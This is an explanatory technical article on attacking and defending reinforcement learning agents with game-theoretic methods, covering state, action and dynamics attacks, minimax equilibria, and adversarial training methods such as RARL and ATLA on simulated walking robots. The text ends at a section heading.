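# Game-theoretic defences for reinforcement learning agents

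## What does it mean to attack and defend a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The method has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and engineers use it for robot control and self-driving cars. Most such agents choose their actions with a neural network, and changing a neural network's input by an amount too small for a person to notice can completely change its output. Researchers first documented this weakness in image classifiers in 2013, and by 2017 several groups had shown it in game-playing agents. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) shifted each pixel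 of the Atari game Pong by at most 1/255 of its range, and an agent that had been winning every game 21 to 0 lost every game 0 to 21.

Defending an agent means training it so that it keeps working under interference of this kind. Game-theoretic defences treat the agent and whatever interferes with it, called the adversary, as two players with opposed interests, and search for a strategy that works well for the agent against the strongest adversary. The adversary may represent a real attacker or the worst case of ordinary problems such as sensor noise, a slipping joint or a gust of wind.

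### A walking robot as a decision process

A common test case is Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, a simulated two-legged robot that moves only in a vertical plane. Six hinges connect its torso, thighs, lower legs and feet. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the agent receives 17 numbers (the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, and the speeds of all these parts) and outputs six torques, each between −1 and 1. At each step it earns 1 point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. The episode ends when the torso drops below 0.8 metres, rises above 2 metres or tilts by more than one radian, or after 1,000 steps (eight simulated seconds).

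The walker's task is modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model for such tasks. An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule P that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the walker, S contains the possible postures and velocities, A contains the possible torque settings, and P is the physics of the simulator.

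A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it turns the 17 readings into a probability distribution over torques. The return is the total reward of an episode. Training algorithms usually maximise the expected discounted total,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t, while the scores in published tables are usually plain sums. A walker that stands still for a whole episode collects about 1,000. One that scores 4,500 must be covering about 3.5 metres a second.

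The usual training algorithm for these robots is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues. PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect experience and making several passes over that experience to update the policy. The updates raise the probability of actions that did better than expected and lower that of the rest. PPO also clips its objective, so that changing an action's probability beyond a set limit within one round does not improve the objective further.

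### Where an adversary can interfere

In their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues list five targets for an attack: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. Tampering with rewards matters mainly while the agent is learning. Once training ends and the agent's network is fixed, an adversary can still tamper with the observations, the actions and the environment's dynamics.

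A state attack changes what the agent observes but not the actual state of the environment. Suppose the walker's torso leans forward by 0.10 radians and the adversary reports 0.05. The policy picks torques that suit the smaller lean, the simulator applies them to the larger one, and the robot starts to tip. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and drives into a wall.

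In an action attack, the agent sees the true state, but the adversary changes the torques before they reach the motors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two common versions. In one, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability. In the other, the environment receives a blend of the two actions. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the defence GRAD, mostly uses a simpler version in which the adversary adds a small perturbation to each action.

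An attack on the dynamics changes P. The body or the ground no longer behaves as it did in training, although the agent's readings are still correct and its torques are applied unaltered. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sorts earlier work on dynamics attacks into disturbances added to the motion, physical parameters that differ from one episode to the next, and dynamics that vary over time. Liang and colleagues, for instance, changed the stiffness of the walker's foot joint. Dynamics attacks overlap with action attacks, since an external push and a wrong torque can have much the same effect on a leg.

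An attack on a reinforcement learning agent is harder to reason about than an attack on a classifier. Mislabelling one image does not affect how a classifier handles the next, but a walking agent that missteps begins its next step from a worse posture. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) point out that perturbations compound over an episode in this way, and that the same disturbance can be harmless in one place and ruinous in another. They give the example of an agent that can lose nearly all its sensor data for a while on open ground and recover, but for which the same loss on a narrow bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, however long it has trained.

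Agents without a neural network can also be vulnerable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in a small grid world that had no network and followed an exactly computed policy, which was optimal as long as the agent's position was reported accurately. An adversary that could misreport the position by a single square repeatedly steered the agent into a trap.

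### The attack budget

With unlimited power the adversary would always win, because no policy can walk on invented data. Researchers therefore give it a budget, ε. In a state attack it may replace the true state s with any ŝ from the set

$$B_\varepsilon(s) = \{\hat{s} : \|\hat{s} - s\| \le \varepsilon\},$$

a ball of radius ε around s. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a measure of length. For these robots the usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change in any single reading. It applies to normalised readings, so that heights, angles and speeds share a scale.

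If three normalised readings are (0.20, −0.50, 1.10) and ε is 0.05, the budget in both of the Zhang papers for the walker, the adversary may report (0.25, −0.55, 1.05) because no reading has moved by more than 0.05. It may not report (0.26, −0.50, 1.10), which moves one reading by 0.06. Under the Euclidean norm, the first report would also exceed the budget, because three changes of 0.05 give a total distance of about 0.087. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and how the readings were scaled.

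The real ball has 17 dimensions, and the adversary gets a new ball at every step, for up to 1,000 steps an episode. Action attacks work the same way, with a ball around the chosen action. PPO's clipping range is also called ε, but it is unrelated. In a standard attack, the budget is the only limit. Liang and colleagues also study temporally-coupled attacks, in which each perturbation must also stay close to the previous one.

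### Natural and robust return

An agent's natural return is its average return with no adversary present. Its robust return is its average return under the strongest attack. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, a walker trained with plain PPO had a natural return of 4,472. Random noise within the budget reduced this to 3,007, and a trained adversary reduced it to 1,086. On Ant, a four-legged robot, their learned adversary reduced the return from 5,687 to −872, which meant the robot was travelling in the wrong direction.

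It is hard to know whether the strongest attack has been tried, and weaker attacks can make an agent look more robust than it is. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues includes another PPO walker, whose return without an attack was about 4,620. Its return stayed above 4,400 under three attacks: random noise, an attack guided by the value estimates from the agent's own training, and one that looks for the observation that changes the agent's action most. A fourth attack, which first learns its own estimate of how good each action is, cut the return to 914.

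Finding the strongest attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Once the agent's policy is frozen, the agent becomes part of the environment, and the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its action is the perturbation and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues used this in 2021 to train attackers with PPO. An optimal attacker exists in theory, but nobody can compute it exactly with 17 continuous readings and a neural network in the loop, and a trained attacker may be weaker. The measured robust return is therefore, leaving aside sampling noise, an upper bound on the agent's true worst-case return. Researchers also have to train the attacker against the finished agent, because a perturbation that defeats one policy may fail against another, and the agent has already had the chance to adapt to any attacker it trained against.

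In practice, researchers have tested agents against many attackers. Zhang and colleagues reported the lowest return over hundreds of them. Liang and colleagues trained attackers from scratch against each finished agent, repeated the agent's own training with ten random seeds, and reported the agent of median robustness. Two papers suggest that a proper test is demanding. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 versions of one learned attack, PA-AD, each trained with different settings. The results were sensitive to those settings, and the paper recommends reporting both the minimum return and the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a full sweep over three kinds of learned attack at about 1,382 CPU-hours for one defence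 in one environment, or eight weeks on a single core. Few older comparisons used attackers on that scale, and a defence can look good simply because the attackers were weak.

### Best responses and equilibria

Game theorists call a game zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Matching pennies is about the smallest interesting example. Two players, Even and Odd, each turn a coin to heads or tails in secret, then reveal it. If the coins match, Even wins a penny from Odd; if they differ, Odd wins a penny from Even. Even's winnings are:

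| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1 | +1 |

A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given opponent. If Odd always shows heads, Even's best response is heads. Odd then does best by switching to tails, Even by switching to tails as well, and Odd by switching back to heads, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. Each player can instead use a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over choices from which the player draws anew each round. If both show heads half the time, neither can gain by changing alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium, and this pair is the only one in matching pennies.

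Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the total the players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other stayed put. Suppose Even shows heads 70% of the time and Odd 60%. On average, Even wins 0.08 pennies a round. Even would win 0.20 by always showing heads, a gain of 0.12. Odd, which now loses 0.08, would win 0.40 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.48. The exploitability is therefore 0.60, and at the equilibrium it is zero. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides the total by the number of players, which would give 0.30, while Liang and colleagues use the total itself.

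The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, concerns zero-sum games with finitely many choices. It states that the highest average payoff one player can guarantee, whatever the other does, equals the lowest payoff to which the other can hold that player. If u(x, y) is Even's expected payoff when Even plays the mixed strategy x and Odd plays y, then

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y) \;=\; v.$$

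The number v is the value of the game, which is zero in matching pennies. The theorem requires mixed strategies. With fixed choices, the left side would be −1, because Odd could always answer with the opposite face, and the middle would be +1.

In the game between an agent and its adversary, each player chooses a whole policy, and the payoff is the agent's return. The agent's robust return is its payoff against the adversary's best response, and an equilibrium strategy secures at least the game's value, v, against every adversary the game allows. Computing exact best responses is infeasible in large games, so Timbers and colleagues trained approximate ones, much as others train attackers. Against weak players in two small games, their neural-network version recovered between 86% and 97% of the exact figure. In a far larger poker game, against an opponent that always calls, it recovered only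 69%, which gives some idea of how much a trained attacker can miss.

Ordinary adversarial training alternates between improving the agent against the current attacker and improving the attacker against the agent. Population methods such as policy space response oracles (PSRO), which GRAD builds on, keep earlier policies for both the agent and the attacker and compute an equilibrium over the two sets. Does this make the agent more robust than training it against only the latest attacker?

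## What kind of game do the agent and the adversary play?

Ordinary adversarial training and population methods both try to solve the same game. Liang and colleagues define this game by a set of policies for the agent, a set of policies for the adversary, and the states, physics and rewards of the original MDP. Before the episode starts, the agent chooses a policy π and the adversary chooses a policy ν. The agent's payoff is its expected return, J(π, ν), and the adversary's is −J(π, ν). A whole eight-second walk therefore counts as one move by each player, like showing one coin in matching pennies.

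The two players have different information. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a state attack in which the adversary sees the true state at every step. The agent sees only the false readings, though it may use its memory of earlier readings and actions to choose the next action. This makes the game partially observable, which means that a player cannot see its full state.

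### Four openings in each time step

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four "subtimes", one for each point at which the adversary can intervene.

| Subtime | What happens without an attack | What the adversary can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The environment enters a new state | The true state |
| 2 | The agent receives an observation | The observation |
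| 3 | The environment receives the agent's action | The action |
| 4 | The agent receives a reward | The reward |

McMahan and colleagues use "state attack" to mean a change to the true state at subtime 1, such as physically moving the robot. In most work on simulated robots, the term instead means a false observation at subtime 2, which is also its meaning below.

At subtime 3 the adversary already knows which action the agent has chosen. Whether the agent gains anything by acting unpredictably depends on whether the adversary knows this.

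### Attacking a fixed agent is an ordinary decision problem

Because an adversary that attacks a frozen policy faces an MDP, it can use the standard methods for solving one. For state attacks, Zhang and colleagues gave the equation to solve in 2020. The policy responds to the false reading ŝ, while the physics act on the true state s. If Ṽ(s) is the return that the agent can still expect from s under the strongest attack, then

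$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B_\varepsilon(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

If the number of states is finite, a computer can find Ṽ by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Standard results about MDPs also apply, so the strongest attack can be deterministic, with one fixed false reading for each true state.

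McMahan and colleagues extend the idea to any combination of the four openings with what they call a meta-MDP. The adversary's state is a record of what it has seen so far in the current time step. The record starts with the true state at subtime 1, and the observation, action and reward are added in turn. When the step ends, the adversary can discard the record. Four moves in the meta-MDP make up one real time step, so the discount factor becomes γ^{1/4}. If the agent's policy uses memory, the record must also include that memory's contents.

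The meta-MDP is manageable when the original problem is small. A grid of 100 cells with five possible moves has at most 60,100 records if the adversary cannot alter the rewards: 100 states, 10,000 pairs of state and observation, and 50,000 triples that add an action. In general, the size of the meta-MDP and the time needed to compute an optimal attack grow polynomially with the size of the original problem. An adversary that knows neither the physics nor the agent's policy can watch the agent interact with its environment and learn an attack with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Learning is the only practical method for the walker, because its readings are continuous.

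McMahan and colleagues computed optimal attacks on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent had 20 steps to go from the top-left corner to the bottom-right one. It earned a point for arriving and another for each step it stayed there, and lost 20 points whenever it entered a cell of lava. Its best route scored 3. The adversary could interfere only in two regions, at the top right and the bottom left. False observations led the agent into the lava and cut the score to −100. Changing the agent's actions forced it into the lava and cut the score to −160. Moving the agent directly did the least damage, although it seems the most powerful attack. The score fell only to 0, because the agent walked straight out of the lava again.

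### What a false observation does to the agent's problem

Even against a fixed state attack, the agent faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which a fixed rule turns true states into observations and the agent must infer its true state from them. If the adversary responds to the agent's policy, that rule also changes whenever the policy changes.

Zhang and colleagues call the resulting model a state-adversarial MDP. It consists of an ordinary MDP and, for each state, the set of false readings that the adversary may report. In an older model, the robust MDP, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities and the agent sees the true state. The robust MDP is better suited to modelling changes in mass or friction than faulty sensors. Some papers use "robust reinforcement learning" for the older problem, and in 2021 Zhang and colleagues warned readers not to confuse the two problems.

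A toy problem from the 2020 paper has three states in a ring and two actions, stay and move. The agent earns one point each time it moves out of state 1 or stays in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, earning a point at every step forever gives a total of 100. An agent that sees the true state can reach this total by moving out of state 1 and then staying put.

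Now let the adversary report any state it likes. It reports state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3. The agent takes the wrong action every time and earns nothing. Four policies compare as follows under the strongest attack:

| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Starting in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
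| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a fair coin at each step | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Here, no deterministic policy that relies on the current observation does as well as the coin flip from all three starting states. Among policies that ignore the past, none is best from every starting state. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must stay whatever it observes, and an agent that always stays earns nothing from state 1. Liu and colleagues avoid this conflict by fixing the probabilities of the starting states and comparing average returns.

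If the agent has memory and knows it started in state 1, it can ignore the reports, move once, stay from then on, and collect the full 100. Without memory it cannot do this, because it would have to move in state 1 and stay in state 2 even when the adversary reports the same thing in both. A walking robot could not ignore its sensors completely, but it could use its last few readings and torques to check whether a reported lean is plausible. Liang and colleagues define the agent's policy as a function of the current observation alone, so an equilibrium among such policies may be worth less to the agent than one that allows memory.

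Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. The return that the strongest attack can take away is at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\cdot \max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B_\varepsilon(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. The distance D_TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two action distributions give to any set of actions. An agent that behaves almost identically on neighbouring readings therefore loses little, which is the reasoning behind several training methods. As a numerical guarantee the bound is very loose. In the toy problem the factor in front of the distance is 19,802, while the most that the agent can lose is 100. The bound is informative only if a false reading changes the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point.

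### How hard it is to compute a defence

McMahan and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard when the adversary can attack observations. No known algorithm can find such a defence in polynomial time in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The result holds even if both players must ignore the past.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a defence problem. It starts with any POMDP in which each state s always produces the same observation, o(s), and builds a game with the same states in which the adversary can report only o(s) in state s. This adversary has no choices, so the best defence against it is the best policy for the POMDP. Earlier work had shown that finding nearly optimal deterministic policies without memory for POMDPs is NP-hard.

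That result concerns the worst case. The adversary in its proof may have to report a state far from the true one, whereas an attack with a small budget can report only readings in the ball around the true state s, including s itself. Liu and colleagues make a similar reservation about their own hardness result for agents that adapt to an unknown attacker. Their proof needs an adversary that can confuse states with very different physics and rewards, so the result may not apply where similar readings mean similar situations. Still, nobody should expect a method to be fast on every such game, and PSRO can take exponentially long on some, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

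The difficulty largely disappears when the agent can trust its observations. Each player then moves in turn, knowing the true state, and the agent can plan backwards from the end of the episode. For action attacks, the value of state s at step h is

$$V_h(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{\tilde a\in B(s,a)}\Big\{r_h(s,\tilde a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(s,\tilde a)}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

For each action a, the agent finds the most damaging replacement ã available to the adversary, then picks the action whose worst replacement does the least harm. This takes polynomial time when the sets of states and actions are finite. The resulting defence is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state (and, in episodes of fixed length, the step number). This state-by-state calculation doesn't work when the adversary falsifies observations, because the same observation may come from many different states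 and the agent must act without knowing which one it is in.

On the lava grid, the computed defence took a path between the two unsafe regions and still scored 3 under the strongest attack. This was possible because the grid happened to have a safe path of the same length. A walker whose adversary can interfere at every step has no comparable safe option.

### Replacing an action or adding to it

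*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) formally models the two common action attacks, using a parameter α between 0 and 1 to set the adversary's power. In the probabilistic action robust MDP (PR-MDP), the adversary's action b replaces the agent's action a with probability α. In the noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), the environment receives the blend (1 − α)a + αb. The paper compares the PR-MDP to a sudden push and the NR-MDP to a constant force, such as extra weight on the robot.

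The difference between replacing and blending matters a good deal for the theory. Let Q(s, a) be the immediate reward for a plus the discounted value of what follows. The value of a state in the PR-MDP is

$$(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q(s,b).$$

The two players' choices appear in separate terms, so neither player needs to predict the other's next action. A deterministic policy is therefore optimal for the agent, and the value is the same whichever player chooses first. The adversary still influences the agent's behaviour, because Q includes the risk of later takeovers. For example, an agent that may lose control at any moment has reason to avoid a cliff edge even when the path along it is shorter.

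The NR-MDP blends the agent's action with the adversary's, and a deterministic policy can guarantee less reward than a random one. Tessler and colleagues show this with a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the blended action. With a weight of α = 0.1 on the adversary's action, if the agent always plays +1, the adversary plays −1, so the blended action is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. No other fixed action does better. If the agent instead plays +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the adversary must choose its action b without seeing which, the expected reward is 0.81 + 0.01b², which is never below 0.81.

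The coin helps only if the adversary cannot see how it landed. In McMahan and colleagues' model, the adversary sees the chosen action before changing it. It would answer +1 with −1 and −1 with +1, and hold the agent to 0.64 again. Two papers on "action attacks" can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a good defence needs randomness, simply because their adversaries see different things. Tessler and colleagues trained deterministic policies for both of their models, and acknowledged that this restriction can leave the agent worse off in the NR-MDP.

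### Who commits first

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player sees the other's choice in advance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that robust training does not work this way, and proposes treating the agent as choosing a policy first and the adversary as replying to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, with the agent as leader and the adversary as follower. In the usual robustness test, too, the agent's policy comes first and the adversary responds to it.

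A small game from *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) shows when the order matters. With the paper's free parameter set to 0.5, the agent's payoffs are:

| | Adversary plays A | Adversary plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 1** | 0 | −1 |
| **Agent plays 2** | −0.5 | 0 |

Suppose that each player must pick a single policy. If the agent commits first, its better choice is policy 2, the adversary replies with A, and the agent gets −0.5. If the adversary commits first, the agent can always reply with a policy that gives 0, so it gets 0.5 more by choosing second.

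That advantage disappears when the players can randomise. If the agent plays policy 1 a third of the time and policy 2 otherwise, it gets −1/3 on average against either A or B. Knowing these probabilities doesn't help the adversary, as long as it can't see which policy the agent has drawn. By the minimax theorem, the best average return the agent can guarantee by committing to a mixture of policies equals the value of the game. McMahan and colleagues use the same equivalence in their Stackelberg game, where an optimal defence is also a Nash equilibrium strategy when the adversary's only aim is to lower the agent's return.

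Liu and colleagues judge a defence by how far its guaranteed return falls below the best guarantee available. They call this shortfall exploitability, although it is only the agent's part of the total defined earlier. In the NR-MDP example, always playing +1 has a shortfall of 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17 if the adversary cannot see the coin.

The equivalence also depends on the game being zero-sum. An attacker may have a goal of its own, such as making the agent imitate a particular policy, and the Stackelberg and Nash solutions can then differ. Designers of a training method may also prefer a game that is not zero-sum. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* points out that a purely hostile adversary has an incentive to create environments that no agent could solve. The agent learns nothing from these environments, or learns to be too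 cautious. The proposed remedy is to also reward the adversary for environments that the current agent finds hard but a much better-informed agent could solve.

The timing of the agent's randomisation also matters. Population methods draw one policy at the start of each episode, whereas the agent in the three-state problem flips a coin at every step. Liu and colleagues proved that, in finite problems, any policy that randomises at every step is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic policies with one draw per episode, though those deterministic policies may need memory. In the three-state problem, an even mixture of "always stay" and "always move" earns only about 17 from state 1, while flipping a coin at each step earns 50. To match the coin flips, the mixture would have to include policies that follow set sequences of stays and moves, which requires the agent to count steps.

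Drawing the agent's policy from several at the start of the episode also makes the adversary's problem harder than attacking one frozen policy. Unless the adversary can see the draw, it too has incomplete information and has to infer from the agent's behaviour which policy it is attacking.

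## How does ordinary adversarial training work?

Ordinary adversarial training keeps only the latest version of the agent and of its adversary, and usually freezes each while the other learns. Some later methods have no adversary policy and instead estimate how much the worst attack would reduce the agent's reward.

### Learning to walk under pushes

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) describes a method, RARL, that trains simulated robots against an adversary that pushes them. The method was aimed less at attackers than at the gap between a simulator and the real world. A robot that learned to walk on carpet may have to walk on ice, and nobody can list every such difference in advance. But a modelling error acts on the robot much like an extra force. High friction, for instance, resembles a push against the direction of motion where a foot touches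 the ground. A robot that can withstand well-aimed pushes should therefore cope better with unfamiliar friction or mass.

Both players see the true state and act at the same moment. On Walker2D, the agent sets its six torques while the adversary chooses four numbers, which make up a two-dimensional force on each foot. If a is the agent's action and b the adversary's, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad b_t\sim\nu(\cdot\mid s_t).$$

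RARL starts both networks from random parameters and repeats two phases:

1. The robot walks while the frozen adversary pushes it. A training algorithm (trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO) uses these episodes to improve the agent's policy.
2. The robot walks again, this time with the agent's policy frozen. The same algorithm improves the adversary, whose reward at each step is −r.

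Pinto and colleagues trained the walker for 500 rounds. Each update uses newly collected episodes and overwrites the previous parameters. Training produces the agent's last policy, and the adversary is no longer needed.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) trained 50 agents per task. The best RARL walker had a natural return of 5,854, against 5,418 for the best one trained without an adversary. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, RARL made almost no difference (3,590 against 3,614). These returns are weak evidence of robustness because they are the best of 50 runs, measured with no adversary present. The more relevant tests changed the robot's mass and the ground's friction after training, and RARL agents generally kept more of their return. They also did better against a new adversary trained on the finished agent, although that adversary pushed in the same ways as the one they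 had trained with.

The adversary's tactics made physical sense. In one task, a cart has to balance a pole. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further and risked running out of track. The cart could have corrected a push the other way more easily, by slowing down.

### Restraining the adversary

The cap on the adversary's force is hard to set. A cap of zero makes RARL the same as ordinary training, while a very high cap makes learning unstable. Even a reasonable cap may not be enough, because the adversary can learn faster than the agent. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) attributes overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training to this difference in speed. A walker that is knocked over at the start of every episode, for example, gets very little practice at walking.

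Several methods limit the adversary's strength during training. Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) increases it on a preset schedule. QARL, from 2024, varies how rational the adversary is, so it acts more randomly at some stages of training than at others. An earlier method from the group behind *Taming the Adversary* penalises the adversary for the squared size of its disturbances and adjusts the penalty as training proceeds.

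Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, make the restraint depend on the robot's posture. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

$$r_{\text{adversary}}=-\big(r_{\text{agent}}+R(s)\big),$$

where R(s) measures how close the robot is to failure. It adds up terms such as max(0, h − torso height), which is zero while the torso stays above a threshold h and grows as it sinks below. The adversary therefore loses reward when the robot is already stumbling, and has less reason to finish it off. Since the two rewards no longer sum to zero, the guarantees of a zero-sum equilibrium don't carry over directly.

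RACER also changes how the players estimate future reward. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains two networks to predict this reward for each state and action, and learns from the lower of the two predictions. Under attack, the predictions can differ widely, which makes the lower one much too pessimistic. RACER therefore penalises the squared difference between the predictions, scaled by their typical size.

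Wu and colleagues tested each finished agent against a new adversary trained to defeat it. On Walker-Run, a walking task with a different reward scale from Walker2D's, RACER scored 300, RARL 258 and QARL 254. On Cheetah-Run, they scored 310, 268 and 293 respectively. RACER had the highest average on all four tasks, but each method had only five training runs and the scores varied widely. On Hopper-Stand, RACER averaged 190 with a standard deviation of 191. The penalty on the gap between critics also had an erratic effect. In a separate test on Walker-Run, the score was 214 without the penalty, 264 at the best strength and 205 at ten times that strength. The results favour RACER, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

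### Training against false readings

RARL's adversary never falsifies what the agent observes. Attacks that do, called state attacks, exploit two weaknesses that Zhang and colleagues separated in 2021. The first is the network's sensitivity to tiny changes in its input, and the second is a policy that takes risks that are too dangerous when its observations are unreliable.

Smoothness regularisation deals with the network. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

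$$L_{\text{PPO}}+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\hat s\in B_\varepsilon(s)}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)\Big].$$

D measures how much the agent's action probabilities change when the reading changes from s to ŝ, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. At each update, a gradient search or a mathematical bound on the network's output approximates the worst ŝ in the ball, and training then reduces the change it causes. This method doesn't require training an adversary. The penalty doesn't include reward, so a disastrous change of action counts the same as a harmless one of equal size. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* illustrates this limitation with a valley that has two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer but wide. In fog, the agent should choose the wide bridge rather than just walk more steadily across the narrow one.

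To change the policy's behaviour, Zhang and colleagues trained it against a learned state attacker. They called the method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). It has the same two phases as RARL, uses PPO to train both players, and switches phase after every update. The agent is trained to maximise its return under the current attacker, and the attacker is trained to minimise that return.

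Suppose a normalised reading is 0.20 and the budget ε is 0.05. The attacker's network outputs a change of 0.08, the program clips this to 0.05, and the agent receives a reading of 0.25. The agent picks torques based on that reading, and the simulator applies them to the true posture and returns a reward of, say, 4. The attacker's record of the step contains the true state, the unclipped change and a reward of −4, while the agent's record contains only the false reading, its torques and the reward of 4. When Zhang and colleagues trained the agent on true states instead, it did worse. PPO discards each batch of records after using it, and the attacker from one round is not kept for the next.

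ATLA can also give the agent a memory, in the form of a long short-term memory (LSTM) network that summarises earlier readings. On the small grid where false positions had steered the memoryless agent into a trap, a controller with just eight memory states almost completely cancelled the effect of the attack. The results on two robots were:

| Training method | Walker2D, no attack | Walker2D, strongest attack | Ant, no attack | Ant, strongest attack |
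|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,472 | 1,086 | 5,687 | −872 |
| PPO with smoothness | 4,487 | 2,908 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA, no memory | 3,138 | 2,213 | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,920 | 3,219 | 5,612 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness | 3,842 | 3,239 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

On Walker2D, ATLA with memory scored about the same with or without smoothness. On Ant, ATLA alone gave little protection, while ATLA with smoothness gave by far the most. Memory without adversarial training did not help much. Under attack, a PPO agent with an LSTM scored 1,259 on Walker2D and −513 on Ant. Training against a weak attacker did not help either. An older method, whose attacker chose false readings from a critic's gradients, produced a walker that scored 733, lower than one with no defence.

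Smoothness alone also improves robustness only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues raised κ step by step on Hopper, but the agent never became as robust as their ATLA agents. At the highest κ, its return without an attack fell to 1,436, less than half that of plain PPO.

### A smaller problem for the attacker

ATLA struggles on Ant partly because its attacker has to choose 111 numbers at every step, one for each reading. Sun and colleagues reduced this problem in 2022 with an attack called PA-AD, which splits the attacker in two. The "director", a policy trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the direction in which to push the agent's action. The "actor" then searches the ball around the true state for the readings that move the action furthest in that direction. This search is a numerical calculation using the agent's own network, so the actor requires no training.

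Ant has eight motors, so the director chooses eight numbers instead of 111. On the walker it chooses six instead of 17. The reduction is largest for image-based agents, such as those that play Atari games, because their readings are thousands of pixels and their actions are a few buttons.

PA-ATLA is ATLA with this attacker. The director and the agent train in turns, and the director's reward is the agent's reward with its sign reversed. Training keeps the latest version of each, while the actor repeats its search at every step because the agent's network keeps changing. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports that PA-ATLA had a higher worst score than ATLA on Ant (2,700 against 2,408), but a lower one on three robots with fewer readings. The smaller search should matter most when there are many readings, which may explain the gain on Ant, but one robot is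 weak evidence for that.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

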